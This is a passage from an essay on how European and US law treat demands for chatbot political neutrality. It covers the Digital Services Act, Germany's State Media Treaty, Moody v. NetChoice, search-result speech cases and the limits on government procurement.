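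European law doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, but leaves them considerable choice about how. Germany's State Media Treaty goes further and, since 2020, has barred large search engines and similar services from discriminating against journalistic content whose visibility they strongly influence. A service discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published ranking criteria without a good reason. A regulator can enforce this rule without deciding where the political centre lies, and the rule resembles Elgesem's proposal that companies publish their policies and follow them. A service also discriminates if its criteria systematically and unfairly hinder some publishers, which is harder to judge.

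### Why the US government can't simply require neutrality from everyone

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that interfere with speech, including companies' speech. In 2021 Texas prohibited large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted how platforms could treat politicians and news organisations. Both states said they were protecting users from biased companies.

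The Supreme Court considered the two laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent both cases back without a final ruling because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that ordered every search engine or chatbot to balance left and right would have the same aim.

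Courts have protected search results on similar grounds. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by writers who said the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden their pro-democracy work from American users. The judge treated Baidu's political choices about its results as protected speech, even though the writers accused it of censoring on behalf of a foreign government.

Chatbots' answers are less certain to have the same protection. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. A company with a detailed written policy on political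 answers has a better claim to protection than one that can't explain its model's answers. By that reasoning, the values in Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's *Model Spec* would help protect those companies from a neutrality law.

Even a disclosure law must be drafted carefully. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that required a company to publish its system prompt, or to keep the promises in its advertising, would probably be easier to defend in court, because the company wouldn't have to give its opinion on a disputed category.

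The government has much more freedom when it buys models than when it regulates them. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions is deciding how its own service communicates, as it does when it writes a leaflet. The executive order relies on this distinction, describing the government as "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but obliged to be careful about what it buys. The argument from equal respect implies that a partisan definition of neutrality is a more serious fault in a system the state pays for than in a private one, because taxpayers on both sides fund it.

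The government's power as a buyer also has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive federal money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what its own programme promoted, but it couldn't use the money to control what the organisations said elsewhere. By the same logic, an agency can insist on a particular version of ChatGPT for its staff, but it probably can't make OpenAI change the version that everyone else uses.

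A company may change the public version anyway, because training a separate model for government customers is expensive. A separate system prompt costs almost nothing, so a rule about prompts needn't affect anyone else. But if a vendor decides that it can satisfy an agency only by changing the training, it has a strong financial reason to sell everyone the same model. A definition of neutrality written for federal offices would then shape answers in other countries.
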